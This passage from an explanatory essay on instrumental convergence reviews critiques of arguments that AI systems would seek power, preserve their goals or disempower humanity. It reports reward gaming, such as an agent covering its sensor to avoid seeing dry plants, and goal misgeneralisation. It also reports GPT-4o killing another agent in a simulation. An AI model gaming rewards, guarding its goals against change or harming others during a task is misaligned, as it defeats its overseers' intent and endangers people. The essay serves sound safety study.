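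Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. For example, it might either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two randomly drawn values, while changing them gives it only one, so if the values have identical distributions, it keeps its desires two times in three. This supports goal preservation, one item on Bostrom's list, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

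The third bias favours actions that allow more choices later, which resembles the result about the two doors. Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same two options again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so randomly chosen desires tend to favour playing. Similarly, a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, because other decision-makers keep giving it new decisions.

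Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, technology or intelligence, though one can still arise in particular decisions. An AI with more energy may well have more choices later, and Gallow accepts that gaining resources and gaining choices sometimes go together. The disagreement is about whether they do so in the decisions a powerful AI would actually face, and no calculation about random desires can settle that. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

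Both critics separate claims that Bostrom treated as one. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power may want only a little. He would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that they would be willing to do so to get it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an earlier step needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and he finds two existing accounts inadequate.

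These objections do not show that the danger is small. Thorstad's own example works because he cares about fairness and the law as well as money, and his criticism shows only that the theorems leave open whether an AI would have comparable scruples.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

The agents in both sets of theorems always find the best possible plan, which no real system does. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, confirmed in a comment on one of his posts that his theorems assume an agent that computes the optimal policy for its reward function. The paper says that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

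In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a follow-up about decision-makers whose behavior can be redirected by changing a parameter. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they speculated that a capable AI trained by rewards may come to pursue goals of its own, and that different rewards would train different goals into it. If so, they wrote, advanced training of this kind would produce power-seeking for most settings of the reward. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they had proved. The claim about "most" settings also has the earlier difficulty, since developers do not pick settings at random. In a forum discussion of this work, Elstner similarly argues that the theorems describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of agents in a certain way, and do not show that a particular agent is likely to seek power. He thinks that Victoria Krakovna's extension of the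 theorems comes closer to showing this.

Another problem is that an AI may not end up wanting what its trainers rewarded, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting trained agents' goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is more general than earlier theory but also more cautious. It defines power and instrumental convergence in an abstract decision-theoretic framework that doesn't rely on one kind of learning agent. Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may have limited value for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For instance,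 whether a laboratory or an army would make its owner more powerful may depend on what the owner wants to do.

### Evidence from trained systems

If random goals are a poor assumption, evidence about the goals of trained systems could replace it. Gallow ends his paper by calling for this kind of research. Some of the existing evidence comes from small systems that found ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Thorstad mentions one that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for having few visibly dry plants. It put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another system had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept chopping as fast as it could out of habit from its training, not to seek power, and destroyed the forest.

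Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes, because language models understand human instructions far better than these systems did. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model could recognise an atrocity, but weak evidence about what a model would do while working on a task.

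In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, by contrast, GPT-4o usually killed the other agent when there was no food, though most of the other models never did. Both situations were imaginary, and GPT-4o rarely attacked once it was told it was playing a game, so neither result reliably shows what its goals are. But a model that refuses to do harm in a conversation may still do it during a task.

The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests one reason for the difference. Under it, an agent holds back only if it cares about those it would harm at least as much as it cares about what it would gain. GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing to spread tumours, whereas an agent in the simulation that held back soon ran out of energy. A test of a model's scruples therefore has to make the model lose something substantial by acting on them.

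Thorstad also argues that no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to what an argument for catastrophe requires, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems. The simplicity of those systems weakens the first point. A program that chops trees in a small simulated world could not disempower anybody, whatever goal it learned, so its failures are weak evidence of how far a more capable system would go.
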